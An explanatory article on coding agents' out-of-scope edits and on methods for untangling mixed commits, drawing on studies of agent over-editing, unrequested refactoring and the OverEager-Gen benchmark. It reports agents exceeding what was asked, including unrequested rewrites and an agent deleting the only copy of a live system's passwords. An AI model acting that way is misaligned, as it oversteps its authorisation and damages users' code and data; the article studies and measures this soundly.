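# Detecting out-of-scope edits in agent-written code with methods for untangling commits

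## Tangled changes and out-of-scope edits

An out-of-scope edit is a change to a program that a request neither asks for nor requires. Such edits have become a practical concern with coding agents, which are programs that use language models to edit a software project's files in response to written requests. An agent told to fix one bug may also rename variables or reword messages in a nearby file. Since about 2013, software engineering researchers have studied a related problem in human work, where developers record unrelated changes together and somebody later has to separate them. Their methods are an obvious candidate for finding out-of-scope edits, although the researchers built them to answer a somewhat different question.

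### Patches, commits and concerns

Programmers keep source code in a version control system, most often Git, which stores a project's history as a series of steps. A patch is a set of changes to the code, written as lines to delete and lines to add. It becomes a commit when a developer records it in the history, usually with a short message describing it. Each contiguous block of added and deleted lines in a patch is a hunk, so a patch that changes the top and bottom of one file and the middle of another has three hunks.

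A concern is a single development purpose, such as fixing a bug, adding a feature or refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does. A tangled change is a patch or commit that mixes two or more concerns. In *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (2013), Herzig and Zeller give the example of a developer who fixes a bug, adds a feature and cleans up some code, then records all three in a single commit. Tangle detection means deciding whether a change is tangled. Untangling means dividing a tangled change into groups of edits, one for each concern.

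A patch's size has little to do with whether it is tangled. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* tells contributors to put a bug fix and a performance improvement in separate patches even when both concern the same driver, but to keep a single change in one patch however many files it touches. Changes can also be split too finely. A companion guide, *Posting patches*, describes a developer who posted the edits to one file as 500 separate patches, which was poorly received.

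One reason developers tangle changes is that separate tasks often require edits in the same places, which makes it laborious to record them one at a time, as Herzig, Just and Zeller (2015) point out in *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models*. Git helps partly by letting a developer choose which lines go into a commit. But as Dias, Bacchelli and colleagues (2015) observe in *Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes*, a line that changed twice since the last commit shows only its latest version, so the intermediate version, which might have belonged in its own commit, is lost.

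### What goes wrong with mixed commits

Dias and colleagues list four activities that tangled changes make harder: review, reverting, integration and the study of a project's history. A reviewer has to follow several lines of thought at once. A developer who wants to undo one faulty change has to revert the rest of the commit too. Whoever merges changes into the main version of the project has to accept or reject the whole commit. Their example is a 2006 commit to Jaxen, a Java library, which moved a method and also reformatted an interface definition. They write that the reformatting was trivial on its own, but that integrating it without the move would have been demanding.

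Tangled commits also make bugs harder to trace. The command `git bisect` uses binary search to find the commit that introduced a bug. The developer specifies a recent commit where the program fails and an older one where it works. Git then selects a commit roughly halfway between them to test, and each result halves the number of commits left to search, so a thousand commits take about ten tests. But the search only identifies a commit. If that commit contains a bug fix, a new default setting and forty renamed variables, the developer still has to work out by hand which of them caused the bug.

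There is less experimental evidence on how tangled changes affect review than the complaints suggest. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), di Biase and colleagues asked 28 developers and students to review about 100 lines of changes to a small Java game. The changes combined a refactoring with a change to how one of the enemies behaves, and the researchers planted three defects in them. Half the reviewers saw everything in one pull request (a proposal to merge a patch into a project), and half saw two pull requests, one for each concern. Reviewers of the tangled version raised six false alarms and the other group raised one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The groups did not differ significantly in defects found (20 in the tangled group, 17 in the other) or in time taken. With so few participants and such a small patch, the experiment could easily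 have missed an effect on defects.

Tangled commits also cause errors in research that mines project histories. If a commit message mentions a bug fix, researchers commonly count every file in the commit as having contained the bug. Herzig and colleagues compared these bug counts with counts taken after untangling and found that, on average, at least 16.6% of source files were wrongly tied to bug reports. They untangled the commits with an automatic algorithm that misplaced some edits, so the figure includes some error. Models that predict only whether a file has any bug were not significantly affected by tangling, but models that predict how many bugs a file has became between 5% and 200% more accurate on untangled data.

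### How common tangling is in human work

Herzig and Zeller manually reviewed more than 7,000 commits from five open-source Java projects. They included only commits whose messages mention a resolved issue report, because an outsider can hardly judge whether a change is tangled without a document describing its purpose. They classified a commit as either tangled or single-purpose only when they had no doubt. By that standard, 7% to 20% of bug fixes were tangled, depending on the project. The range was the same in the 2015 follow-up.

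These percentages are lower bounds, and the true rates may be much higher. Of 3,047 bug-fixing commits, the two researchers marked 298 as tangled and 251 as single-purpose, and left 2,498 undecided. More than half of the commits they could classify were tangled, but that share can't be applied to the undecided ones, because tangled commits are easy to recognise when their messages mention extra work. Of the tangled commits, 73% combined two tasks. *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (2026) cites studies in which over 90% of tangled commits involve three concerns or fewer.

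Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained data set and analysis of tangling in bug fixing commits*, reviewed the other available counts and found them hard to reconcile. One study found that 22% of bug-fixing commits were tangled, while two others counted changed files instead of commits and found 28% and 50%. Much of the difference arose because the studies defined tangling differently. For instance, the study that found 50% counted every pure addition of code as tangled, including additions that may have been the fix.

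Their own study labelled individual changed lines in commits that fix bugs in 28 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation. The 64 researchers they recruited labelled 289,904 changed lines in 3,498 commits, covering 2,328 bugs. Four people independently gave each line one of six labels, and a label stood if at least three of them agreed on it. The table gives the share of lines under each label, for all changes and for production code alone (Java files other than tests and examples).

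| Label | All changed lines | Production code |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes to the bug fix | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Test | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Documentation | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Whitespace only | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactoring | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| No label with three votes | 14.9% | 17.4% |

From these labels, Herbold and colleagues estimate in their abstract that 17% to 32% of all changes in bug-fixing commits fix the bug, or 66% to 87% within production code. Their results section gives somewhat higher ranges, 22% to 38% and 69% to 93%, so the estimates are best read as approximate. The production estimates are far above the 49.2% in the table because they describe the typical commit. In the median commit, 75% of the changed production lines belong to the fix, and in many commits nearly all of them do, but some commits contain many other changes, which lowers the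 share across all lines.

The largest part of the remainder is tests, and Herbold and colleagues call adding tests to a bug fix good practice, so the remainder should not be read as unrequested work. The labels closest to an out-of-scope edit are "refactoring" and "unrelated improvement". Labellers were to use the second for improvements the fix did not require. Refactorings appeared in 7.8% of commits and unrelated improvements in 2.9%. Both figures are probably too low, since the labellers disagreed most often over these kinds of line. The projects are all mature Java projects with orderly issue tracking, and teams with less orderly practices may well tangle changes more.

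### Whether edits belong together and whether anyone asked for them

Untangling determines whether any two edits serve the same purpose. Scope depends on how each edit relates to the request, which is the issue text, prompt or ticket that the developer or agent received. An edit is out of scope if it is neither requested nor needed for the requested change. A supporting edit, which the request does not name but the requested change needs, is in scope, such as an update to code that calls an altered function. Four cases show how purpose and scope differ.

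Herzig and Zeller quote the commit message "Fix JRUBY-1080 and JRUBY-1247 on trunk." The commit is tangled because it deals with two separate bug reports. If the request was to fix both, every edit in the commit is still in scope.

Another of their messages reports the fix of an issue and adds that the commit "also contains some formatting and cleanup". This commit is also tangled, but this time, if the issue described only the bug, nobody requested the formatting and cleanup.

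Suppose a user asks for a fix to a crash and gets back a patch that only moves a class to another directory and updates every reference to it. Because the patch has one purpose, an untangling method should put all its edits in a single group. That grouping is correct, even though the whole patch is out of scope.

If the user had asked for the class to be moved, the same patch would be single-purpose and fully requested. Whether a patch is in scope therefore depends on the request as well as the code, so a method that uses only the patch cannot tell these two cases apart, however well it groups edits.

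The kind of edit also doesn't determine whether it is out of scope. Herzig and Zeller note that when a misleading method name caused a bug, renaming the method should count as part of the fix. The same rename in a patch for a different bug would be out of scope. The studies of human commits relied on something like a request to make such judgments. Herzig and Zeller needed the issue reports to judge tangling at all, and Herbold's labellers judged each line against a known bug. An automatic untangling method that uses only the code has no such reference point.

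### The example patch

The running example is a small invented patch. A user reports that a network program drops connections after five seconds even when they have set a longer timeout. An agent asked to fix this bug returns a patch with six hunks.

| Hunk | Edit | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrects the comparison, so that it checks the waiting time against `limit` and no longer against the number 5 | In scope |
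| 2 | Changes the default timeout in the configuration file from 0 to 5 | In scope |
| 3 | Adds `limit` to the signature of the function that makes the comparison | In scope |
| 4 | Adds a test that sets a timeout of 20 seconds and checks that the connection is still open after 10 | In scope |
| 5 | Renames the variable that holds the waiting time from `t` to `elapsed` | Out of scope |
| 6 | Rewords three log messages in another file, which handles logins | Out of scope |

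Hunk 1 is the fix itself. Hunk 3 adds the `limit` input that the comparison needs to the function's signature, the line that states its name and inputs. The new input takes its value from the configuration unless a caller supplies another, so existing calls can stay as they are. Hunk 2 is also necessary, though it looks optional. The old code never read the timeout setting, so a default of 0 did no harm. Once the comparison reads the setting, that default would drop connections almost at once for everyone who had not chosen a timeout.

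The program would run without the test in hunk 4, so the test is in scope more by convention than by necessity. *Small CLs*, a page in Google's code review guidance, says that a change should include its related test code. ("CL" is short for "changelist", Google's word for a patch under review.) Hunk 4 would be out of scope if the request expressly ruled out new tests.

Hunk 6 is unrelated to timeouts. The rename in hunk 5 is also out of scope, because the user did not ask for it and the fix works just as well with the old name. This case is less clear-cut, and many reviewers would let it pass, because the new name is arguably better and Google's page allows small cleanups, such as fixing a local variable name, inside a bug fix.

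An ideal untangling would put hunks 1 to 4 in one group and hunks 5 and 6 in a group each, but it would not mark which of the three groups the user had requested. Even this grouping is harder to find than the table makes it look. Hunk 2 belongs with the fix although it is in a different file, as hunk 6 is. Hunk 5 belongs in its own group, although it is only a few lines above the corrected comparison and concerns a variable that the comparison uses.

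The rename also affects hunk 1, where the corrected line now reads `elapsed > limit`. Undoing hunk 5 alone would leave that line referring to a variable that no longer exists. To keep the fix and drop the rename, a developer would have to write `t > limit`, which appears in neither the old code nor the new. Herbold and colleagues told their labellers to count a line that combines a bug fix with another change as part of the fix, and the labellers reported that they rarely saw one.

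## How often coding agents add unrequested edits

No reliable figure exists yet for the share of agent patches that contain out-of-scope edits. Getting one would require comparing a large sample of patches with the requests behind them, much as Herbold's labellers read human bug fixes line by line. Researchers have instead counted what is easier to detect, such as refactorings, edits beyond the smallest known fix, and edits to unexpected files. Their results differ widely between agents and models, and one extra clause in the request can change them considerably.

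### Two pull requests that went too far

*Refactoring Runaway* (2026), by Tian, Zhang and colleagues, opens with two real cases. In the open-source project balatro-rs, one issue was a request to remove three lines of dead code, which is code the program never uses. The agent's pull request changed 16,881 lines in 89 files, and developers compared its effect to a buffer overflow, a type of security flaw. In celestia-core, the task was to raise a timeout so that an unreliable test would stop failing. The agent also added defensive code, which guards against bad inputs or failures that may never occur. A reviewer objected that test code doesn't need it and asked for the patch to "limit the changes to absolute minimum".

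### Refactorings in fixes for Java issues

To measure how often agents add unrequested edits, Tian and colleagues used Multi-SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues and the patches human developers used to resolve them. Its public repository already contained agent patches for 128 Java issues, from 12 language models each run in three agent frameworks (the software that lets a model search files, edit them and run commands). Of the 4,608 attempts, 441 produced an empty patch and 474 produced a patch that could not be applied to the code. Tian and colleagues also dropped two patches that rolled a whole project back to an older version, which left 3,691 patches.

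They read the issues to confirm that none was mainly a request for refactoring. Then they ran RefactoringMiner, a rule-based detector for Java code, and treated every refactoring it found as tangled.

| Who wrote the patches | Patches with a tangled refactoring | Refactorings per patch |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 25.85% | 1.19 |
| Agentless | 22.04% | 0.38 |
| OpenHands | 14.68% | 0.26 |
| All three frameworks | 21.43% | 0.66 |
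| Human developers | 36.72% | 1.75 |

By this measure, all 12 models had lower rates of tangling than human developers, ranging from 11.46% for Doubao-1.5-pro to 28.78% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tian and colleagues suggest that the frameworks' rates differ because some, like SWE-agent, let the model choose its own steps, while others, like Agentless, follow a fixed sequence. But OpenHands also lets the model choose its steps and has the lowest rate, so this freedom can't be the whole explanation.

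The agents' most common refactoring was a small one, giving part of an expression its own variable. Human developers more often moved a block of code into a separate method. The agent patches covered 73 kinds of refactoring and the human patches covered 46, but there were 29 times as many agent patches, so the difference is weak evidence that agents refactor in more varied ways.

Comparing each agent patch with the human fix for the same issue gives a rough check on whether the agent's refactoring was necessary. Only the agent refactored in 393 cases (10.65%), and only the human developer did in 942 (25.52%). Agents refactored in 16.7% of their patches for issues that people had fixed without refactoring, compared with 29.7% for issues where the human fix included it. Some of the agents' refactoring was therefore probably part of the task.

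The 10.65% comes closest to a rate of out-of-scope edits, but it could be too high or too low. A refactoring that the issue never mentions may still be needed. RefactoringMiner counts an added parameter as a refactoring, so if the example patch were written in Java, the new `limit` input in hunk 3 would count, as would the rename in hunk 5. The reworded log messages in hunk 6 would not. Comparison with a human fix is also imperfect, because two correct fixes can need different supporting edits, and a refactoring that appears alongside a human one may still be unnecessary. When Tian and colleagues had two language models judge whether refactorings were necessary, the models rejected 46% and 58% of those they assessed.

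Some of the detected refactorings were accidents. In a patch for Gson, a Java library, SWE-agent running GPT-4o overwrote the top of a source file with part of an unrelated test class. RefactoringMiner recorded this as moving a class. The overwrite kept the patch from compiling, although the repair itself was sound.

Tian and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how refactoring relates to whether a patch compiles and whether it passes all the tests. They adjusted for the difficulty, type and length of the issue, the model and framework, the size of the patch and its overlap with the human fix. Refactoring was associated with lower odds of compiling (odds ratio 0.42, p < 0.001). If a patch without refactoring had a 50% chance of compiling, an otherwise similar patch with refactoring would have about a 30% chance. Refactoring was not significantly associated with solving the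 issue, measured by passing all the tests (odds ratio 1.09, p = 0.54).

Refactorings of whole methods had worse results, with odds ratios of 0.23 for compiling and 0.22 for passing the tests. Those that removed something had better results (2.50 and 4.56), though only 114 patches contained one. These results don't prove that refactoring broke the builds. In one failed patch that Tian and colleagues examine, the agent added a parameter to an inherited method when it should have written a second version of that method. The change looked like a refactoring but was a mistaken attempt at the fix. The test results are also noisy, since 17 of the 128 human patches fail the benchmark's own tests.

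The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their rates may not hold for current agents.

### Edits beyond the smallest known fix

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) studied over-editing in more recent models. They define over-editing as a working repair that changes more code than the minimal fix requires. They took 400 short Python functions with known correct solutions and broke each one by inserting one or two small errors, such as `<` in place of `<=`. The smallest repair is known because it just reverses the errors. Half of these repairs change a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and none changes more than two lines.

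To measure the excess, Zhu and colleagues compare the broken function *C* with the known repair *G* and the model's repair *M*:

*E* = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

Here *d* is the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. A value of 0 means the model's edit was as small as the known repair. At 0.30, the extra edits amount to about 30% of the function's tokens. The calculation ignores comments and formatting and covers only repairs that pass the tests.

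Every model received two versions of the request. The plain version asked it to fix and complete the function, and the other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

| Model (with reasoning) | Excess, plain request | Excess, added clause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.075 | 0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.159 |
| GPT-5 | 0.438 | 0.228 |
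| Average of all 50 settings | 0.195 | 0.131 |

The added clause reduced the excess in all 50 combinations of model and amount of reasoning. The average share of functions repaired also rose, from 81.5% to 83.7%. Newer models did not always edit less. GPT-5.5 had a smaller excess than GPT-5, but Claude Opus 4.7 had a slightly larger one than Claude Opus 4.6.

In one task, the bug was a single off-by-one boundary. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which validated the inputs, converted data types and resampled a curve. A one-line repair of the boundary passes the same five tests.

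Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the kinds of extra edits in 8,195 working repairs from five models. Their breakdown implies that about 47% of these repairs contained at least one recognisable kind. Among the 530 repairs with the most extra editing, 64.2% added defensive code and 63.2% rewrote how the function processes its data. A person checked 100 repairs with a lot of extra editing and found unnecessary edits in 79 and a legitimate alternative fix in 17, but could not decide about the other four.

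The experiment shows that many models rewrite working code when a tiny repair would do, and that they do it less when told not to. The 47% doesn't measure the rate of out-of-scope edits in everyday work. The plain request was to "fix and complete" the code, and a model could reasonably take "complete" as an invitation to add things. The models also received one function at a time, about ten lines long on average, so they had no wider project to edit.

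Training can also reduce unrequested edits. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward for passing the tests, and its average excess on new kinds of bug was 0.189. When the reward also penalised extra edits, the excess was 0.050 and slightly more repairs passed.

### Edits to unexpected files

Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, tested an agent based on OpenAI's Codex in a company's private code base of more than 2,900 Java and XML files. They wrote 40 maintenance tasks, such as adding a field to a response or changing a validation rule, and listed in advance which files each task should change. The agent did each task twice, once with only the request and once with the request and a generated list of which files it could edit, should only read, had to change or must leave alone.

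Without the list, the agent made 56 extra edits and missed 62 expected ones. With it, the agent made 22 extra edits and missed 34 expected ones. The reported accuracy scores imply that extra edits made up about 55% of the agent's edits without the list and 23% with it.

Many of these extra edits were probably attempts at the requested change, made in the wrong place. An agent that edits the wrong file makes an extra edit and also misses an expected one, and both extra and missed edits fell when Eun and colleagues supplied the list. The pilot covers only one code base, with a single run per task and condition, but it is one of the few studies that compare an agent's edits with what each task called for.

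### Pull requests on GitHub

Studies of public pull requests have larger samples, but researchers usually know little about what the developer asked the agent to do. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests generated with Claude Code in early 2025 with 567 human ones from the same developers and projects. The median number of lines added was 48 for agent pull requests and 24 for human ones. The median number of files changed was two for both.

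In a sample of accepted pull requests, 39.9% of those written by agents had several purposes, compared with 12.2% of those written by humans. Much of this difference may not be tangling, because the most common combinations joined a feature, a fix or a refactoring with tests, which are normally in scope.

Project maintainers accepted 83.8% of the agents' pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. Among those accepted, 54.9% of the agents' and 58.5% of the human pull requests needed no revision. When developers did revise the agents' work, they mostly fixed bugs (47.7% of revised pull requests), updated documentation (29.0%), refactored (27.1%) or corrected style (23.4%). These categories describe the reviewers' changes, so they don't measure how often reviewers removed unrequested code. The reasons for rejection add little information, since Watanabe and colleagues attribute 3.3% of rejections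 to excessive size and 64.1% came with no explanation.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026), a much larger comparison, found the opposite pattern for size. Among 24,014 merged agent pull requests and 5,081 merged human ones, the agents' were typically smaller. The clearest differences were in the number of commits, files touched and lines deleted. The effect size for files was 0.45, which means that in random pairs of one agent and one human request, the human request touches more files 45 percentage points more often than the agent request does.

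Differences between the samples probably explain much of the disagreement. Watanabe and colleagues studied only Claude Code and matched authors and projects, whereas Ogenrwot and Businge pooled several agents across many projects without matching. Ogenrwot and Businge also found that pull requests from Claude Code and Codex varied more in size than those from other agents. Typical values can also hide extremes. In their data, agent pull requests averaged about 18 commits and human ones fewer than five, but the typical human request had more commits than the typical agent request, so a minority of agent requests must have had very many commits.

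Patch size is as poor a guide to scope as it is to tangling. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) compares patches by Claude Opus 4.6 with reference patches and cautions that two patches with equal counts may still change different files or follow different designs.

### Actions that a patch does not record

An agent can also go beyond a request without editing any code. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents OverEager-Gen, a benchmark that measures this behaviour on harmless requests. An action counts as overeager if it changes something or reads sensitive data without explicit or implicit authorisation from the request.

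In one scenario, the agent has to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the two rubbish files and asks about the rest. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

Qu and colleagues generated 500 scenarios by varying a set that experts had written. Each contains one or more traps, which are forbidden actions that the agent might plausibly take. For each scenario, a scripted cautious run had to trigger fewer traps than a scripted overeager run. The researchers recorded the agent's shell commands and internal tool calls during each test, and compared the files before and after. They then used fixed rules to determine whether the agent had triggered a trap.

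They made about 7,500 runs with four agent products and six models. The share of runs with an overeager action depended heavily on the product:

| Agent product | Overeager runs, range across models |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.8% to 27.7% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.0% to 16.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% to 13.8% |
| OpenHands | 0.2% to 4.5% |

The rate for Sonnet 4.6 was 27.7% in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to permissions, since OpenHands asks before continuing and the other products ran with permissive settings.

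The wording of the request also mattered. In 76 paired scenarios with Claude Code, 0% to 3.9% of runs were overeager, depending on the model, when the request included a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do. Without that paragraph, the rates were 15.8% to 21.1%. In the full set of 500 scenarios, where other features also varied, the gap between requests with no stated boundary and those with an explicit one was only about three percentage points. The detection rules also raise some false alarms. People who reviewed 50 runs agreed with 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged and found no overeager runs that the rules had missed.

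Many of these actions never appear in a patch. Projects normally keep password files out of version control, so a patch would not show the deletion of `.env.old`. Reading a private key changes no file, and sending a message or installing a program on the user's machine happens outside the code base. Other traps would be visible in a patch, such as removing a login check from the source code. The overeager rates therefore can't be used as a rate of out-of-scope edits, and a tool that examines only patches would miss much of what OverEager-Gen measures.

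### Kinds of unrequested edit

The table sorts unrequested edits by what they change and gives the nearest available count for agents or models. The percentages have different denominators, so they do not show which kind is most common. "Large over-edits" are the 530 repairs that GPT-5.5 labelled for Zhu and colleagues. The figures for dependencies and configuration come from scenarios designed to elicit such edits.

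| Kind | Example | Nearest count |
|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | Renaming a variable | In 10.65% of patches, the agent refactored and the human fix did not (Tian and colleagues) |
| Formatting | Re-indenting a file | No count of unrequested cases; 7.5% of sampled agent pull requests had style as a purpose (Watanabe and colleagues) |
| Defensive code | Checking for inputs that never occur | 64.2% of large over-edits (Zhu and colleagues) |
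| Dependencies | Installing an extra package | 0% to 20% of runs in package scenarios, depending on the product (Qu and colleagues) |
| Configuration | Changing a setting that the user never mentioned | 0% to 45% of runs in configuration scenarios (Qu and colleagues) |
| Extra features | Adding a legend and grid to a plot | 23.6% of large over-edits (Zhu and colleagues) |
| Changed behaviour | Writing results in a different format | 34.7% of large over-edits (Zhu and colleagues) |

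One patch can contain several of these kinds of edits, and each counting method misses some of them. In the example patch, hunk 5 renames a variable. A refactoring detector or a comparison with the smallest fix would detect the rename, but a count of unexpected files would miss it because the fix has to change that file anyway. Hunk 6 rewords the login messages, which the file count would detect but the refactoring detector would miss.

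## Rules based on location, history and known kinds of edit

The oldest untangling methods are hand-written rules. Some group edits by where they are in the code or by what changed together in the past. Others pick out particular kinds of edit, such as a change of indentation or a renamed variable.

### One group per file

The simplest rule makes one group for each changed file. It needs no knowledge of the programming language, and it works well because developers tend to organise files by purpose, so a small task often stays inside one file. *AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) merged runs of consecutive commits by the same author into single patches and tested how well different methods could recover the original commits. The file rule did best of the simple rules and beat two of the four language-model agents. In *Evaluating Untangling Tools* (2023), a comparison on 809 real bug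 fixes in Java, the file rule beat both dedicated untangling tools.

The comparison on bug fixes probably makes the file rule look better than it is. About half of the fixes had only one purpose, and the scoring left out tests, comments and files in other languages. After these exclusions, a fix was often a single-purpose change to one file, which the file rule gets right without having to separate anything.

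The file rule cannot separate two concerns in the same file. In 35.4% of the 800 patches that Lin and colleagues tested, at least one file contained hunks from different commits. The rule also breaks up any concern that covers several files, as 59.5% of the original commits did. One patch, which contains a timeout fix, a refactoring of an option parser and some release details, shows both problems. The fix has parts in a source file, a type file and a test file, and the source file also contains some of the refactoring. The rule splits the fix by file and groups the part in the source file with the refactoring.

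### Scoring pairs of edits

Herzig and Zeller's 2013 algorithm uses location as one clue among several. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the change into operations. Each operation adds or deletes either a method call or the definition of a method (a function that belongs to a class). Replacing the call `b.bar(5)` with `A.foo(5f)` produces one deletion and one addition.
2. It scores every pair of operations with five "confidence voters". Each voter uses one clue and is meant to give a value between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (closely related).
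3. It combines the votes for each pair into a single score and enters the scores in a triangular matrix, which holds each pair once. At this point every operation is a group of its own.
4. It merges the two groups with the highest score, updates the matrix and repeats.

| Voter | Clue |
|---|---|
| File distance | How many lines separate two edits in the same file, relative to the file's length |
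| Package distance | How far apart two files are in the project's package structure |
| Call graph | How short a chain of method calls connects the two edits |
| Change coupling | How often the same pieces of code changed together in earlier commits |
| Data dependency | Whether both edits read or write the same variable (1 if they do, 0 if not) |

The change-coupling voter is a co-change rule. If most past commits that touched one file also touched another, the rule classifies new edits to both files as probably related, even when nothing in the code connects them.

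After a merge, the algorithm scores two groups *P* and *Q* by their most closely related members:

conf(*P*, *Q*) = max conf(*p*, *q*), for *p* in *P* and *q* in *Q*

Herzig and Zeller chose the maximum because two groups can belong together while having little in common overall. But with this choice, a single misleading link is enough to merge two separate concerns.

Without a stopping rule, the algorithm would keep merging groups until only one was left. It can stop either at a fixed number of groups or when no remaining score exceeds a threshold. In all their experiments, Herzig and Zeller stopped it at the correct number, which they knew in advance. For human work, a commit message that lists two issue numbers might indicate how many groups to expect. Somebody checking an agent's patch for unrequested edits usually won't know the number, and anyone who did would already know whether the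 patch was tangled.

To test the algorithm, they merged real commits that they had judged to be single-purpose, so they knew which commit each operation belonged to. They wanted the mixtures to resemble what a developer might plausibly tangle, so they combined commits only if the commits touched nearby packages, touched files that had changed together before, or came one after another from the same author. The commits in a mixture were at most 14 days apart.

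| Commits in the mixture | Operations in the right group |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 58% |

These are averages over four Java projects. For mixtures of two commits, the results ranged from 71% for Google Web Toolkit to 92% for JRuby. A random split into two groups would score about 50%, because the scoring matches the algorithm's groups to the original commits in whichever way gives the highest score.

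The test cases also differ from out-of-scope edits. Every commit in a mixture resolved an issue, so the algorithm had to separate complete pieces of work from each other. An agent's unrequested edit is often a stray rename or an extra check inside the requested work, and the 80% may not hold for such edits. The labels are uncertain too. Saarland University's *Untangling Changes*, the study's companion page, warns that the researchers were outsiders to the software projects and could not guarantee that the commits they labelled single-purpose really were.

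### The pair scores on the example patch

Half of the six-hunk example would be invisible to the algorithm in its original form. Correcting a comparison (hunk 1), changing a configuration value (hunk 2) and renaming a variable (hunk 5) neither add nor delete a method call or definition, so they produce no operations. The same clues can still be used to compare whole hunks:

| Hunks | Evidence that they belong together | Same concern? |
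|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | Same function, a few lines apart, both use `elapsed` | No |
| 1 and 3 | Same function, slightly further apart, both use `limit` | Yes |
| 1 and 4 | The test reaches the function through a chain of calls | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | None, unless the two files often changed together before | Yes |
| 1 and 6 | None, unless the two files often changed together before | No |

The fix to the comparison (hunk 1) merges with the rename (hunk 5) first. The rename is between the fix and the function's signature (hunk 3), so it is closer to the fix than the signature is. The rename and the signature score equally with the fix on the other clues, so no choice of voter weights can rank the signature above the rename.

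Hunk 3 joins next because of its link to hunk 1, followed by the test in hunk 4. If the algorithm must stop at three groups, it returns hunks 1, 3, 4 and 5 together, with hunk 2 and hunk 6 each on their own. Two of the six hunks are in the wrong place, because the rename is in the same group as the fix and the new default timeout is outside it. The file rule makes both mistakes and also separates the test from the fix.

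These errors would lead a reviewer who kept only the largest group to accept the rename and lose a configuration change that the fix depends on. A stricter threshold would not help, because any threshold high enough to exclude the rename would also exclude the signature change that the fix needs.

The voter based on the project's history might correct the placement of hunk 2 if developers had often changed the network code and the configuration file together. But if they had often changed the network and login files together, it would group the reworded log messages with the fix.

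### Matching parts of a patch with past commits

Co-change rules use only the record of which pieces of code changed together. *Hey! Are You Committing Tangled Changes?* (Kirinuki, Higo and colleagues, 2014) and *Splitting Commits Via Past Code Changes* (Kirinuki, Higo and Kusumoto, 2016) instead use the content of past changes. Their rule treats a commit as tangled if it includes an earlier commit, according to *UTANGO* (2022), a paper on a later untangling method.

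Suppose a developer once made a commit that only added a call to close a file after use. If a later commit adds the same call along with a new feature, the rule marks it as tangled because it includes the earlier change. The earlier commit suggests that the edit can stand alone, whereas co-change, a history of changing together, suggests that two edits belong together.

As *UTANGO* points out, the rule misses tangled commits whose parts have never occurred before. Nobody is likely to have reworded the same three log messages in the same way before, so the rule would probably miss hunk 6 of the example patch. The rule should work better for chores that recur in much the same form, but a match doesn't prove that an edit is out of scope. For example, hunk 2 is a necessary part of this fix even if somebody once changed the default timeout in a commit of its own.

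Trivial edits in past commits also weaken rules based on history. In *Non-Essential Changes in Version Histories*, Kawrykow and Robillard (2011) built a simple co-change tool that recommends other methods to edit when a developer changes one. They removed trivial edits from the history it learned from. Where this changed the recommendations, the share that was helpful rose from 21.9% to 24.2%, but the number of helpful recommendations fell by about 4%.

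### Whitespace, comments and other non-essential edits

Filters for trivial edits can also run on the patch under review. The command `git diff -w` hides differences in whitespace. *Revisiting Method-Level Change Prediction* (2025) notes that ChangeDistiller, a tool for comparing versions of Java code, also ignores changes to comments. The tool compares syntax trees, which represent code as nested statements and expressions, so the layout of the text doesn't affect the result.

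Whitespace filters can remove many edits. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), a study of what happens to code after developers merge it, found that 18.8% of content modifications touched only whitespace. But the filters are not safe in every language. In Python, a whitespace edit can change what the program does, because indentation determines which statements belong to a loop or condition. A whitespace or comment filter would find nothing in the example patch.

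Kawrykow and Robillard went further and looked for what they call non-essential changes. These are cosmetic edits that generally leave the program's behaviour alone and reveal little about the work behind a commit. Apart from whitespace and comments, their list includes:

- renaming a local variable
- updating references after something else has been renamed
- giving an expression its own variable
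- writing a type's full name in place of its short one (`java.util.List` for `List`)
- adding or removing a redundant keyword, such as `this`

Updated references can make a small change look large. In Azureus, a file-sharing program, one commit altered more than 700 lines in 77 methods across 55 classes. The developer had renamed a single class from `Constants` to `ConstantsV3`, and nearly all the other edits resulted from the rename.

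DiffCat finds edits caused by renames by comparing the code twice. It first compares the old and new versions to collect the renames, then puts the old names back into the new version and compares again. If a difference disappears in the second comparison, a rename caused it. For example, `newValue = val` becomes identical to `old = val` once `newValue` is changed back to `old`.

Undoing the rename in the example patch would turn `elapsed > limit` into `t > limit`, which keeps the fix without the rename. It would also remove the misleading link between hunks 1 and 5, so it makes sense to undo renames before scoring pairs. The voters would still leave hunk 2 outside the fix.

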